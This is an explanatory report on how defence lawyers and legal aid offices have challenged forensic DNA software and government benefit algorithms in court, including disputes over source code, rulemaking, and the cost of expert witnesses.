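Three appeal judges reversed the trial judge in February 2021. They held that when prosecutors rely on new probabilistic genotyping software, a defendant who shows a "particularized need" can have the source code and development records under a protective order. (New Jersey's highest court later applied that phrase to facial recognition in *Miles*.) The trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; how to protect the company's property; and anything unusual about the case. Pickett met the test largely because Adams had written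 a detailed 24-page declaration.

The judges used Perlin's estimate against his company, reasoning that if reading the code took more than eight years, a supervised visit with pen and paper was not meaningful access. They also pointed to a model order that a federal court in California uses in patent cases. The order contains no automatic financial penalty, even though a leak in such cases could cost a company a fortune.

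Prosecutors had relied on 36 validation studies and on rulings from other states. Only seven of the studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those. Eighteen courts had refused access to the code. Several of them followed a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that cited two studies, both co-written by Perlin. The New Jersey judges called the resulting line of rulings a "house of cards".

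The judges' treatment of STRmix is less convincing. Outside experts told them that code review had uncovered a mistake affecting 60 criminal cases, and that laboratories had to issue new ratios in 24 of them. The judges repeated the claim about code review, but elsewhere in the opinion they accepted that testing had found STRmix's errors first. According to a newspaper report they cited, the old and new ratios appeared to be the same. STRmix (2021) complained within two weeks that several briefs had misdescribed its software. The episode shows that a validated program can contain errors, as its makers acknowledge, but it doesn't show that finding them takes a code review, for which FST is the better example.

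### The vendors' reply

Courts elsewhere have mostly sided with the vendors. A Georgia judge refused access to TrueAllele's code in February 2026, according to a list of rulings kept by Cybergenetics. The next month the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a similar demand in *United States v. Anderson*. Perlin welcomed that decision in the Forensic Magazine article *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, asking why anyone would read code for ten years when they could "simply test the software on data".

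Pennsylvania police found a handgun in Hunter Anderson's home. The crime laboratory could not interpret the four-person DNA mixture on it, but TrueAllele reported a ratio of 11.5 trillion. According to National Law Review, the courts found the program reliable, citing 42 validation studies, eight of them peer reviewed, and a false-positive rate of 0.005%. The appeal judges thought it mattered little that Perlin had co-written seven of the eight, since anonymous scientists had reviewed them. They also noted that the defence could have tested the software but had not. Perlin says Anderson's lawyers had access to a computer that ran TrueAllele, with data from the case and the validation studies.

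The vendors have a good argument on that last point, because an expert can measure a program's errors with a working copy, which some vendors supply. In 2019 a judge in Washington, DC, refused to order disclosure of STRmix's code because its owners already offered defence experts the code, a trial version and validation records on request, according to the PR Newswire press release *DC Court Rules STRmix Source Code Inspection Is Available, But Unnecessary* (2019).

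The defence licence from STRmix (2024) suits one-time users. It lasts 60 days, covers a single case, and forbids any attempt to extract the source code. A defence office that wants to test STRmix again for its next client needs a new licence.

Perlin also ran five other programs on the data from Anderson's gun, and all of them linked him to it. This is good evidence that a coding error peculiar to TrueAllele did not create the link, but weaker evidence about the size of the ratio. In Perlin's own figures, the five programs' ratios range from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, a ten-billion-fold difference, although National Law Review described them as similar to TrueAllele's. Some programs use more of the information in a DNA profile than others, so the spread doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. But the programs' agreement can't rule out a mistake in the shared data, such as contamination of the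 swab, or show how the results would change if the alternative source of the DNA were a relative.

Cybergenetics also reported that only one person in 146 trillion would match the gun as strongly as Anderson did. No study could observe an error that rare, so the figure has to come from a calculation.

### Testing on samples like the defendant's

The US government's review of the field, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), supports part of the vendors' reply. The reviewers, writing for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for mixtures and judged reliability by tests on known samples. But they said those samples must be about as complex as the one in the case. A good average across many kinds of mixture does not show that a program works on a faint trace from four people.

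NIST set out to assess, from public data, how reliable mixture analysis is. The reviewers concluded that they could not say how reliable likelihood ratios are overall, mainly because no true ratio exists to compare them with. They also found that public validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need for an independent assessment. Several laboratories offered to show them unpublished studies in private. The reviewers declined, reasoning that outsiders would then just have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory. Perlin points out that a criticism in NIST's draft, about a lack of accepted criteria for difficult mixtures, does not appear in the final version. The final version does keep the complaint about public data.

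Abebe and colleagues had already proposed a way to turn "samples like this one" into a definite test, which they call *robust adversarial testing*. The defence carries it out in three steps:

1. It assembles the *data universe*, ideally a record of every possible input along with the program's output and the true answer. In practice this means pooling validation studies and public collections, one of which has several hundred mixtures of two, three and four people.
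2. It picks features of the defendant's sample and pulls out the known samples that share them. If his sample held 100 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA from two people, one group might contain every mixture with 95 to 105 picograms, another every two-person mixture, and a third the mixtures that fit both descriptions. Each group stands for a distribution of inputs, $Q$, and together they make up a family, $F$.
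3. It chooses a performance check, for instance that the rate of false inclusions stays below some threshold.

The program, $A$, passes only if it passes in every group:

$$\text{check}(A, Q) = \text{Pass} \quad \text{for every } Q \text{ in } F$$

The last condition keeps a high average accuracy from hiding a group of samples on which the program does badly. Abebe and colleagues imagine a program that is always right on 99% of mixtures and always wrong on the other 1%. Every defendant whose sample is in that 1% gets a wrong result, despite the program's high overall accuracy. The test would catch this if those samples had a feature in common and the defence thought to select for it.

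If a group has too few samples to estimate the error rate with confidence, the program fails. Missing data therefore counts against the prosecution, whereas in *Anderson* the judges held the missing tests against the defendant.

A prosecutor could fairly object that few programs would survive. To be 95% confident that false inclusions occur less than once in 1,000 comparisons, a tester needs about 3,000 independent comparisons without a single one, and she needs them in every group. Bad luck also accumulates. If a sound program has a 5% chance of failing each check, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent checks:

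$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Abebe and colleagues accept that too many groups, or groups that are too narrow, would rule out all statistical software. Evidence law already bars irrelevant tests, so a defence team can't simply collect a program's known failures. But the paper leaves open what happens when the prosecution disputes the choice of groups or threshold, and it doesn't test the method on a real program.

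Defence lawyers have since moved towards this kind of argument. Tamar Lerer, a New Jersey public defender, argued in Pickett's appeal that only a full review of the source code could catch and correct errors. In January 2025 she challenged STRmix in the prosecution of Paul Caneiro. She argued in *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Lerer, 2025) that a defendant's code review could never replace independent testing of the software. The defence had by then reviewed STRmix's code, though she described the review as limited.

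Much of Lerer's argument concerned samples. Bode, one of two laboratories that used STRmix in the case, had validated it on only two mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied 25 picograms and 5% of the DNA, and on none with less. It had not tested the effect of relatives. Lerer said Bode then reported results for samples near or beyond those limits. She also cited laboratory studies in which relatives of a true contributor were at significant risk of being falsely included with a high likelihood ratio.

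These are one side's claims, but they show how much a lawyer can do with a laboratory's validation records, which are easier to get than source code and much quicker to read. The lawyer still needs people who can interpret the records. The defence called five witnesses, including Adams, who had also examined FST and supported Pickett's request.

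## How have legal aid offices challenged benefit algorithms?

Paul Caneiro's lawyers called five witnesses to challenge one DNA program. Legal aid lawyers have stopped benefit algorithms with far less technical help, mostly by showing that an agency had failed to explain the software or had adopted it unlawfully. Their main arguments need very different amounts of technical knowledge:

| Argument | What the challenger has to show | What it takes |
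|---|---|---|
| Lack of notice | The agency did not explain why a person's benefits fell | The letter she received |
| Skipped rulemaking | The agency adopted the tool without the public notice the law requires | The agency's published notices and the law on rulemaking |
| Irrational results | The tool gives many people the wrong amount | Clients' records and officials' sworn answers |
| Statistical invalidity | The data or formula cannot predict what people need | The formula, its data and a statistician |

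Brown, Richardson and colleagues reviewed a decade of these lawsuits for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*. They warned that victories can be temporary and almost always come late.

### Home care in Arkansas

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, pays carers to help disabled and elderly people who might otherwise need a nursing home. In Arkansas, nurses from the state's Department of Human Services used to visit each person and decide how many hours of care to allow. Until 2013 they asked about 30 questions, according to *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas handout for clients. They then switched to a questionnaire with more than 280 questions but still set the hours themselves, up to 56 a week for physically disabled adults.

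In January 2016 the department took that decision away from the nurses. They still asked the same questions, but software now used the answers to sort each person into one of 23 groups, a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). The department had fixed the weekly hours for each group, from 6 to 81. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Chief Justice John Dan Kemp (2017) noted that a nurse who thought someone needed more care could not move that person to another group. Correcting one answer in such a system may change nothing, or it may move a person to a different group and change her hours sharply.

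The month before the switch, an official wrote to everyone on the programme that it was getting a new name and that they would "continue to receive the same services". But the next reassessments cut people's hours of care. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, went from 56 hours a week to 32, though his condition had not changed. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 to 19. She later testified that she had gone without food because she couldn't prepare it, and had stayed in soiled clothing.

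About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by Kevin De Liban, who led the litigation for Legal Aid of Arkansas. But in its court filings, the office reported that 47% of people had lost hours and 43% had gained them, based on the department's data up to May 2016. So the tool also moved care from some people to others, and Legal Aid argued that the most severely disabled had lost the most.

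Legal Aid first sued in federal court, on behalf of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, Judge D. P. Marshall (2016) refused in July to suspend the questionnaire or the programme. The lawyers obtained the algorithm through discovery and questioned witnesses under oath. The case went to a three-day trial in October.

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, Marshall (2016) ruled that the department had not properly told Jacobs why her hours had fallen. From then on, it had to give reasons that referred to her answers, her group and the algorithm. But Marshall rejected her claim that the department lacked *ascertainable standards*, meaning rules clear enough for her to check its decision against. According to Brown and colleagues, he held that the department had met that requirement by handing over the algorithm in the lawsuit. A few weeks earlier, a West Virginia judge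 had ruled against that state because it kept the factors and weights in its formula secret. An agency can therefore strengthen its legal position by disclosing its formula, even if few of the people affected can understand it.

The work was costly, even though the winning argument didn't require statistics. Legal Aid asked for $151,560 in legal fees and received half, plus $8,007 for depositions (sworn interviews before trial), according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. The department rewrote its letters but kept using the groups.

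### Readopting the same tool

In January 2017 Legal Aid tried a different argument in state court, on behalf of Ledgerwood, Jones and five others. Their hours had fallen by 43% on average. Arkansas law requires an agency to announce the substance of a new rule and invite comments before adopting it. The department had published the RUGs rule in a 242-page packet in 2015, but in the official notice it mentioned the programme's new name and a rise in the personal care rate from $4.19 to $4.50 per 15 minutes, and left out the new way of setting hours. A department official admitted the omission in court.

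On that basis, Kemp and his colleagues upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs, and in May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. The lawyers won protection for thousands of people by comparing a notice with a rule, without having to show that sorting people into 23 groups poorly predicted how much care they needed.

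For the same reason, the victory didn't last. The department issued an emergency rule within days and kept using the formula. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. The department then invited comments, held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule. Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October 2018, less than five months after imposing it, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Brown and colleagues describe the readopted tool as amended. The department had also appealed against the ban, but *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Womack, 2019) dismissed the appeal as moot because the department had since followed the proper procedure.

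De Liban nevertheless counts the campaign as a win, with some justification. The orders kept thousands of people's hours in place while his office ran workshops on how the algorithm worked, helped clients make videos about their lives, and briefed journalists. He says that press coverage forced the state to fix errors in the algorithm and that legislators eventually told it to drop the system. The department switched to a different method in January 2019. Within months, about 30 people told Legal Aid that they had lost their place on the programme altogether because the new tool rated their needs as either too low or too high to qualify.

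Legal Aid's best-known payout came from a lawsuit over this second system. Three people appealed against cuts made in 2019, and the department reduced or ended their care before the appeals were decided, although the Constitution entitled them to keep it until then. The office had warned the department about this practice at least 18 times since 2016. States are generally immune from claims for damages, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the officials responsible could be personally liable. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements*, the 2023 settlement paid $460,000, including legal costs, and required better appeal procedures for roughly 11,000 people. The settlement did not change how the department calculated care.

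### Examining the formula in Idaho

In Idaho, people with developmental disabilities began calling Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, to say that the state had cut their Medicaid budgets by 20% or 30%. He expected a simple case, but officials told him that their method for calculating the budgets was a trade secret, he recalled in an interview with Stanley (2017), *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*. The ACLU sued in January 2012, and within weeks a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

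It turned out to be a spreadsheet. An assessor entered a person's needs, and the tool started from a fixed sum and made an adjustment for each answer:

$$\text{budget} = \text{constant} + \text{adjustment}_1 + \text{adjustment}_2 + \dots$$

One woman's budget began at $24,476.75. The tool subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought it to $30,167.94 before further adjustments. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but checking whether $3,190.68 was the right deduction for age requires the records from which the state derived it.

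Those records were poor. State analysts started with 3,512 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many others had identification numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The analysts built the tool from the 733 records that their software could use. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho wrote that 66% of the records were lost, but the share is 79% by his own figures.

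The state replied that the final sample was still large enough to be statistically significant. A large sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct the bias that results if the missing records differ from the ones that remain. The state's own analyst had found one region substantially underrepresented.

Winmill held that the tool violated due process because it was unreliable enough to take benefits away arbitrarily. This is the strongest ruling against an algorithm in any of these cases, but it rests mostly on state employees' admissions. One estimated that up to 10% of people would get an inadequate budget and another estimated about 15%, but nobody had checked the actual number. The staff knew that the tool needed recalculating every year and had not done it. When people could still ask for a human review, the state raised 62% of the budgets it reconsidered, though those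 who asked probably had the weakest budgets to begin with.

The challengers proved that the formula produced irrational results, but Winmill did not rule on the statistical flaws that the ACLU's experts also found in its structure. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the tool, and settling the matter would have required another hearing, so he told the parties to work out a plan together.

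They probably could not have done so without technical help. The state objected to paying for the hours lawyers spent investigating the tool, but Winmill awarded the fees because understanding it "was crucial to the prevailing arguments". Eppink estimated the cost of testing it at about $50,000. The court awarded $400,234 in legal fees for the first four years, more than twice what Legal Aid of Arkansas had requested for its federal case.

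Expertise was scarce on the state's side too. Eppink asked each official he questioned to explain how the assessment became a dollar figure, and each named somebody else who would know, until they "were pointing around in a circle". The expertise gap in benefits cases can therefore be smaller than it looks from outside, and a challenger who pays for one good analysis may understand the system better than the people who run it.

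Arkansas had revived its tool with better paperwork, but the ruling prevented Idaho from doing the same. The parties settled in 2016, and almost a decade later the state had yet to introduce a fair system, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official who supervises compliance, to speed up the process.

Winmill ruled that people must be able to use the assessment booklet behind their scores when they appeal, despite its publisher's objections. Secrecy became an issue again in 2023, when the state wanted to consider a new assessment tool whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. A magistrate judge wrote that such a ban "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho.

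### Asking for public records

A lawyer can also seek information before bringing any claim about benefits. In 2020, Legal Aid of Arkansas received many calls from people who had applied for unemployment benefits in the spring and heard nothing. Its lawyers had read that the state was using an algorithm on claims, and after the home-care case they took this as a warning sign. Trevor Hawkins, one of the lawyers, describes what followed in *How a Small Legal Aid Team Took on Algorithmic Black Boxing* (2022), an interview published by the privacy group EPIC.

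Hawkins used the state's freedom of information law to obtain a contract with a company hired to build the algorithm. He then took a search term from the contract and asked for every record since March 2020 that contained "algo" or "algorithm". The office had suspected the algorithm because of its own earlier work, so it was acting as what Galanter calls a repeat player.

The agency delayed, so Legal Aid sued and obtained tens of thousands of pages, some completely blacked out. The agency claimed it was a law-enforcement body because it investigated fraud. It also argued that disclosure would give dishonest applicants a competitive advantage over honest ones. The Arkansas Supreme Court rejected both arguments in June 2022.

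By then the people who had called in 2020 had waited months for money, and some never received any. Hawkins blames the algorithm for much of the delay, but the court decided only whether he could see the records, not whether the software worked. The records should help the office respond faster next time. De Liban warned that legislators might respond to the ruling by adding a new exemption to the law. He and others had already launched the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub to help offices share this kind of knowledge.

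### The agencies' case for standard tools

Agencies have good reasons to want a formula. Two nurses may give the same person different hours of care, and a person who loses out can't inspect a nurse's judgement any more easily than a spreadsheet. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that federal officials approved its programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. During the court case, one of those officials wrote that they "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Legal Aid said that the department could go back to letting nurses decide, but if the email was accurate, federal officials would not have approved that.

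Stopping a tool also affects people who are waiting for help. When Griffen lifted his ban, the department had a backlog of almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 overdue reassessments. The 43% of people whose hours had gone up also might not have wanted to return to the old method.

These points support consistent treatment, but a formula can be consistent and wrong. Idaho officials argued that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, and Winmill answered that hundreds of budgets could still be inadequate even if the average was adequate. A state can also standardise the assessment questions without automating decisions, as Arkansas did between 2013 and 2015. Combining a formula with human review, as Idaho did before it abolished the review, would keep most of the consistency and catch some of the errors. The reviewer would need written criteria, or people would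 again complain that decisions were subjective.

### Robodebt

In Australia, lawyers found an argument that the government could not overcome by consulting the public and trying again. From 2015, under a scheme the public called Robodebt, the welfare agency looked for overpayments by dividing a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout. The agency then sent her a debt notice for benefits she had been entitled to.

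Victoria Legal Aid challenged one such debt on behalf of Deanna Amato. It argued that an average is not evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight, so the agency had no legal basis for the debt. In November 2019 the government conceded the case in the Federal Court. It later refunded hundreds of millions of dollars, and a royal commission with power to compel testimony investigated how the scheme came about.

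The argument challenged the calculation itself and did not require a statistician to prove it. It worked because the arithmetic was simple and the law defined entitlement for each fortnight. American home-care law is vaguer about how many hours of care a person with a given disability should receive, so lawyers there can seldom show that a specific step in a formula is unlawful.

### *Bessey v. Nebraska*

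A pending case in Nebraska relies mainly on procedural arguments. Nicholas Bessey has a developmental disability, and the state pays for services that let him live outside an institution. In September 2025, the state's Department of Health and Human Services told his sister and guardian, Angela, that his budget level would be "Intermediate". The department gave no dollar amount and said the level had not changed, but his annual budget was falling from about $194,000 to $126,000, according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026).

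The department had assessed him with interRAI, a standard questionnaire used in many places. At a hearing in January, the family pointed out wrong answers, including ones about his health conditions, his medications and the unpaid help he received. The department upheld the cut, reasoning that the family had not shown that correcting any of the answers would change his funding level. But the family had no way to show this, because the department's rules do not set out how answers determine that level and its witness refused to identify the factors behind the decision, according to the petition.

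Legal Aid of Nebraska filed the amended petition in March 2026 and announced the case in May, with three other nonprofits, including TechTonic Justice, which De Liban now runs. The lawyers argue that the department gave inadequate notice, skipped the required rulemaking and relied on criteria too vague to challenge. They want a judge to bar the current process until the department adopts lawful rules, and to let people whose funding rose under interRAI keep the increase. Like the Arkansas lawyers, they could win and then see the department readopt the tool. But families would then have published criteria, which they could use to work out whether a wrong answer had lowered a budget.

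The department defends interRAI as comprehensive and more accurate than the tool it replaced. State law also requires the department to set funding by an "objective assessment process". The National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* page lists no ruling so far.

Political pressure has moved faster than the court. In August 2026 the department hired a consulting firm to review interRAI (Dunker, 2026, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*). Disabled people, their families and four state lawmakers asked the governor to pause cuts until the review was finished (Gonzalez, 2026, *Advocates of Nebraska's 'most vulnerable' call on Pillen to pause funding cuts*). At the end of the month the department said it would invite proposals from vendors (Adams, 2026, *Nebraska DHHS announces a Request for Proposals in light of concerns*).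 In October the father of a disabled person sued the department for delays in releasing public records (Stanton, 2026, *Nebraska Disability Advocate Sues DHHS Over Public Records Delays*).

The department chose the consultants and will choose the vendor, so neither step gives families an expert of their own. If the state replaces interRAI before a judge rules, it may also argue that Bessey's challenge is moot. If the judge agreed, his lawyers would have to start again by challenging the new tool.

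## How does the market for expert witnesses treat poor clients?

People who dispute a benefit cut generally can't make the state pay for an expert of their own. Poor criminal defendants in the United States often can, but their lawyers first have to find someone who understands the software, convince a judge that the case needs that expert, and hope the expert will accept the court's rates.

### The right to an expert

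The constitutional right comes mainly from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985). Oklahoma charged Glen Burton Ake with murdering a couple and wounding their two children, and his only defence was insanity. State psychiatrists had examined whether he was fit to stand trial, but not whether he had been sane at the time of the crime. The judge refused to pay for a psychiatrist to assess this, so the jury heard no expert evidence on it from either side. Oklahoma law presumed Ake sane unless he raised a reasonable doubt about his sanity. The jury convicted him and sentenced him to death.

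The justices weighed the defendant's interest in an accurate verdict, the state's interest in not paying, and how far an expert would reduce the risk of error. They thought the state's interest was weak. More than 40 states already provided psychiatric help in some circumstances, and a state, unlike a private litigant, has no legitimate interest in an advantage that makes the verdict less accurate. Psychiatrists disagree, so jurors need to hear from both sides. The justices ruled that when a defendant's sanity is likely to be a significant issue, the state must give him access to a competent psychiatrist who will examine him and help to prepare and present his defence. He is entitled to only one psychiatrist and has no right to choose which.

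Much of this reasoning would also apply to DNA software, because jurors can't assess it themselves and specialists disagree about it. But Ake's case concerned psychiatry and the death penalty, and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote separately that nothing in the ruling applied to other kinds of case. In *Vickers v. Arizona* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide whether the right covers even the diagnostic tests a psychiatrist might need. Abebe and colleagues call the law on other kinds of expert ambiguous.

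Some state courts have gone much further. In North Carolina, a poor defendant who shows a need can have any type of expert, in any criminal case and on pretrial questions, according to the NC Defender Manual's *Experts and Other Assistance* (2026), a handbook for the state's defence lawyers. A defendant who has hired a lawyer can also qualify if he can no longer afford an expert. Federal law and many state statutes separately provide for the experts that an adequate defence requires, so lawyers often don't need to make a constitutional argument, though they still have to persuade a judge that the defence requires the particular expert they request.

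In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), the Supreme Court considered the case of a defence lawyer who had used a firearms expert he knew to be inadequate, because he wrongly believed the state would pay no more than $1,000. The Court held that his failure to ask for more money fell below the standard the Constitution requires of lawyers. The decision makes it risky for a lawyer to accept a low fee limit without checking whether a judge can raise it.

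*McWilliams v. Dunn* (2017) raised the question of whether a poor defendant must have an expert who works only for the defense. The trial judge had ordered an evaluation of James McWilliams at the sentencing stage, according to Jackson & Campbell's *Supreme Court Clarifies Expert Psychiatric Assistance In Indigent Defendant Cases*. But nobody helped his lawyers interpret or use the resulting report, and the justices ruled that Alabama had not done enough. They didn't decide whether the expert must work only for the defense, but they called this the "simplest way" to comply, as the NC Defender Manual notes, and said that most jurisdictions seemed to do it already.

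### Finding an expert and asking for the money

A North Carolina lawyer looking for an expert might ask colleagues, search the state defence agency's database or go through university staff directories. The lawyer interviews a candidate and then asks a judge for a specific sum. The request should give the expert's name and qualifications, the work to be done, the hours it will take, and the reason the defence can't manage without the expert.

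Courts tend to reject vague or sprawling requests for experts. North Carolina's Supreme Court dismissed one motion as a fanciful "wish list" because it sought ten kinds of help, ranging from metallurgy to canine tracking. A "mere hope or suspicion" that an expert will find something useful isn't enough either, but a lawyer doesn't have to show that the prosecution's expert is wrong. In two North Carolina cases, fingerprints were the only direct evidence placing the defendant at the scene, and the courts held that this alone entitled him to a fingerprint expert. By the same logic, a defendant should have a strong claim to a DNA expert if a likelihood ratio is the only evidence connecting him to a gun. His claim is weaker if there is other evidence against him, even though the ratio may be what persuades the jury.

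A request for expert funding is harder to write when the case involves software, because the lawyer may need an expert to tell her what an expert could find. An expert she is considering can explain this, but must do so before any judge has agreed to pay for the expert's time. The search for an expert also takes time the lawyer needs for the rest of the case.

Like a request to the laboratory, a request for money can reveal the defence's strategy if the prosecutor hears it, so lawyers ask to make it *ex parte*, without the prosecutor present. The U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* requires federal judges to hear such requests in private and keep them sealed until the case ends. In 1993, North Carolina's Supreme Court recognised a right to a private hearing in cases about mental health experts, and most judges there now extend it to other experts on request. If a judge refuses a private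 hearing, the lawyer has to argue in front of the prosecutor or give up the expert.

An approved expert might never testify, but she can still read the laboratory's records, point out what is missing, and suggest questions for the defence lawyer to ask the prosecution's analyst. If she testifies, the defence lawyer first asks about her training and experience. The prosecutor may object that she is not qualified, and the judge decides whether she may give an opinion. The prosecutor then cross-examines her on her findings, and often on her fee and how regularly she works for the defence.

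### Who knows the software

The people who know a forensic program best usually work for the company that sells it or the laboratory that runs it. Police and laboratories buy the software, as Abebe and colleagues point out, so a vendor's employees are unlikely to tell the defence about the program's weaknesses. One of Jin and Salehi's interviewees suggested that a government analyst may worry about her job if she helps the defence. University researchers are more independent, but some vendors refuse them the licences they need to study the software.

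Few experts are left to work for the defence, and defenders all over the country want the same ones. Nathaniel Adams, for example, worked for the defence in the FST, Pickett and Caneiro cases. A prosecutor can use such a record to suggest that a witness is partisan. Defence experts do have a financial interest of their own, since lawyers are unlikely to rehire someone who always agrees with the laboratory. But the shortage of experts would also explain why the same ones appear repeatedly.

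### What experts charge and what courts pay

Recent American prices come from a survey of people who work with electronic evidence, mostly for lawsuits. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 20 of 47 respondents put the price of forensic testimony above $550 an hour, up from 14 of 53 in the previous edition. The samples are small, and respondents reported what they believed the going rate to be, without showing invoices. Robinson runs the company that publishes the survey and is chief marketing officer of a firm that sells forensic services, and some respondents have ties to one or the other. The figures describe digital forensics in a largely commercial market, so they are a better guide to the rates a defender has to compete with than to what a DNA expert would charge her.

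Thomas Riley, the public defender in Douglas County, Nebraska, which includes Omaha, asked for an extra $45,000 to pay experts in the 2026–27 budget year. That would pay for about 82 hours at $550 an hour. Riley told The Reader that the experts he needs charge $100 to $300 an hour, at which the money would cover 150 to 450 hours, and that some work for free. He has used a STRmix specialist from Scotland. Even 450 hours is not much for an office that wants second opinions on ballistics, handwriting and fingerprints as well as DNA.

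Don Kleine, the county's chief prosecutor, replied that his office spends a lot on experts too. He has a point, because a defence expert who finds a weakness may force the prosecution to hire someone to answer her, and the public pays for both. But Kleine gave no figures, and prosecutors usually have an expert already, since the analyst who ran the software is usually a salaried laboratory employee. Riley expects costs to rise further because he thinks courts will soon hold that defence lawyers have a duty to explore challenges to scientific evidence, and *Hinton* already points that way.

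Public bodies often set expert witnesses' fees. *Expert Fee and Expense Applications* (2022), from the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, lists that state's rates. The English figures come from Computer Weekly.

| Who pays | For what | Rate or limit |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | DNA and other crime-scene experts | $100 an hour |
| North Carolina | Computer and digital forensics experts | $150 an hour |
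| North Carolina | Experts with a PhD | $200 an hour |
| US federal courts | Any expert, with prior approval | $3,000 in total, unless judges allow more |
| US federal courts | Any expert, without prior approval | $1,000 in total, unless a judge allows more |
| English legal aid | Locating a mobile phone | £83 an hour |
| English commercial clients | Similar analysis | £200–£300 an hour or more |

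The federal limit of $3,000 pays for 15 hours of work at $200 an hour, or about five and a half at $550. At the reading speed that Mark Perlin claimed for TrueAllele's source code, five and a half hours would cover about 55 of its 170,000 lines. A lawyer can exceed the limit to get a serious examination of software, but only if the trial judge certifies that the work is unusual in character or length and a senior appeals judge also approves the extra money.

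North Carolina adds $10 or $20 an hour for long experience and pays half rate for travel and for waiting to testify. It pays only the expert the judge approved, not assistants or subcontractors. That rule suits a fingerprint examiner better than a software reviewer. Under North Carolina's rules, each of the biologists and statisticians Adams wanted to consult in Pickett's case would need separate approval.

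The state can pay more when a field is new and has few experts, or when a lawyer has asked at least five people and none would work at the standard rate. Software experts may well qualify for higher pay, but collecting five refusals takes time. The standard rates have hardly moved. The North Carolina Administrative Office of the Courts' *Application and Order for Defense Expert Witness Funding* (2015) lists the same $100, $150 and $200. Since July 2026, the North Carolina General Assembly's *2026 Appropriations Act* (2026) has required the defence agency to get legislators' approval before changing them.

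In England, low rates and quality rules together drove Angus Marshall out of criminal defence work, which earned him around £25,000 a year. Marshall is a digital forensics expert and university lecturer whom the barrister Tim Forte had used for years. He told Computer Weekly that accreditation would cost between £10,000 and £30,000, or 40% to 120% of that income, and that he would also need a quality manager. His insurers wouldn't cover him without accreditation. Accreditation is meant to protect defendants too, by keeping bad experts out of court, but it is harder for an expert working alone to afford than for a police unit, which can spread the cost over thousands of cases.

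Forte says that when the defence can't find an expert, the trial either starts late or goes ahead without one. The conviction of Jodie Rana shows what can go wrong. A jury convicted her in 2015 after prosecution experts used signal data from her phone to argue that she had been at the scene of an arson attack. A second expert later showed that she could have been much farther away, and the conviction was overturned.

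### Late payment

Experts usually have to wait for their money. In the federal system, the court normally pays after the case ends, though judges should allow interim payments when the case lasts more than 90 days or the bill passes $4,000. A university professor can perhaps afford to wait, but someone who runs a small forensics business has to pay staff in the meantime.

In 2025 the federal courts ran out of money to pay private lawyers who represent poor defendants, along with their investigators and experts. Congress had given the judiciary's defence programme $130 million less than it asked for, and payments stopped on 3 July (Fortune, 2025). NACDL's *The Impact of Criminal Justice Act Payment Delays* (2025) presents survey responses from 132 lawyers and other defence workers about the effects. An expert in New Mexico had put off all work on these cases. A lawyer in North Carolina said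 his client was stuck in a county jail because a witness needed for the sentencing hearing would not testify until the funding returned. People with serious problems were probably more likely to respond, so the survey doesn't show how common these problems were.

By the time payments resumed in mid-November, the courts owed the lawyers about $98 million, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026). Congress fully funded the programme for 2026, and one lawyer who represents his colleagues in Virginia expected no shortfall. Even so, the delay gives experts with commercial clients a reason to put those clients first.

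### Volunteers

One answer to high fees is to find experts who will work for free. PDQuery, a nonprofit that Abebe and colleagues described in 2022, matched public defenders with volunteer technical experts. The Pro Bono Institute's *ExpertConnect Flyer* advertises a similar service for pro bono lawyers, with a network that includes economists, forensic accountants and specialists in electronic evidence.

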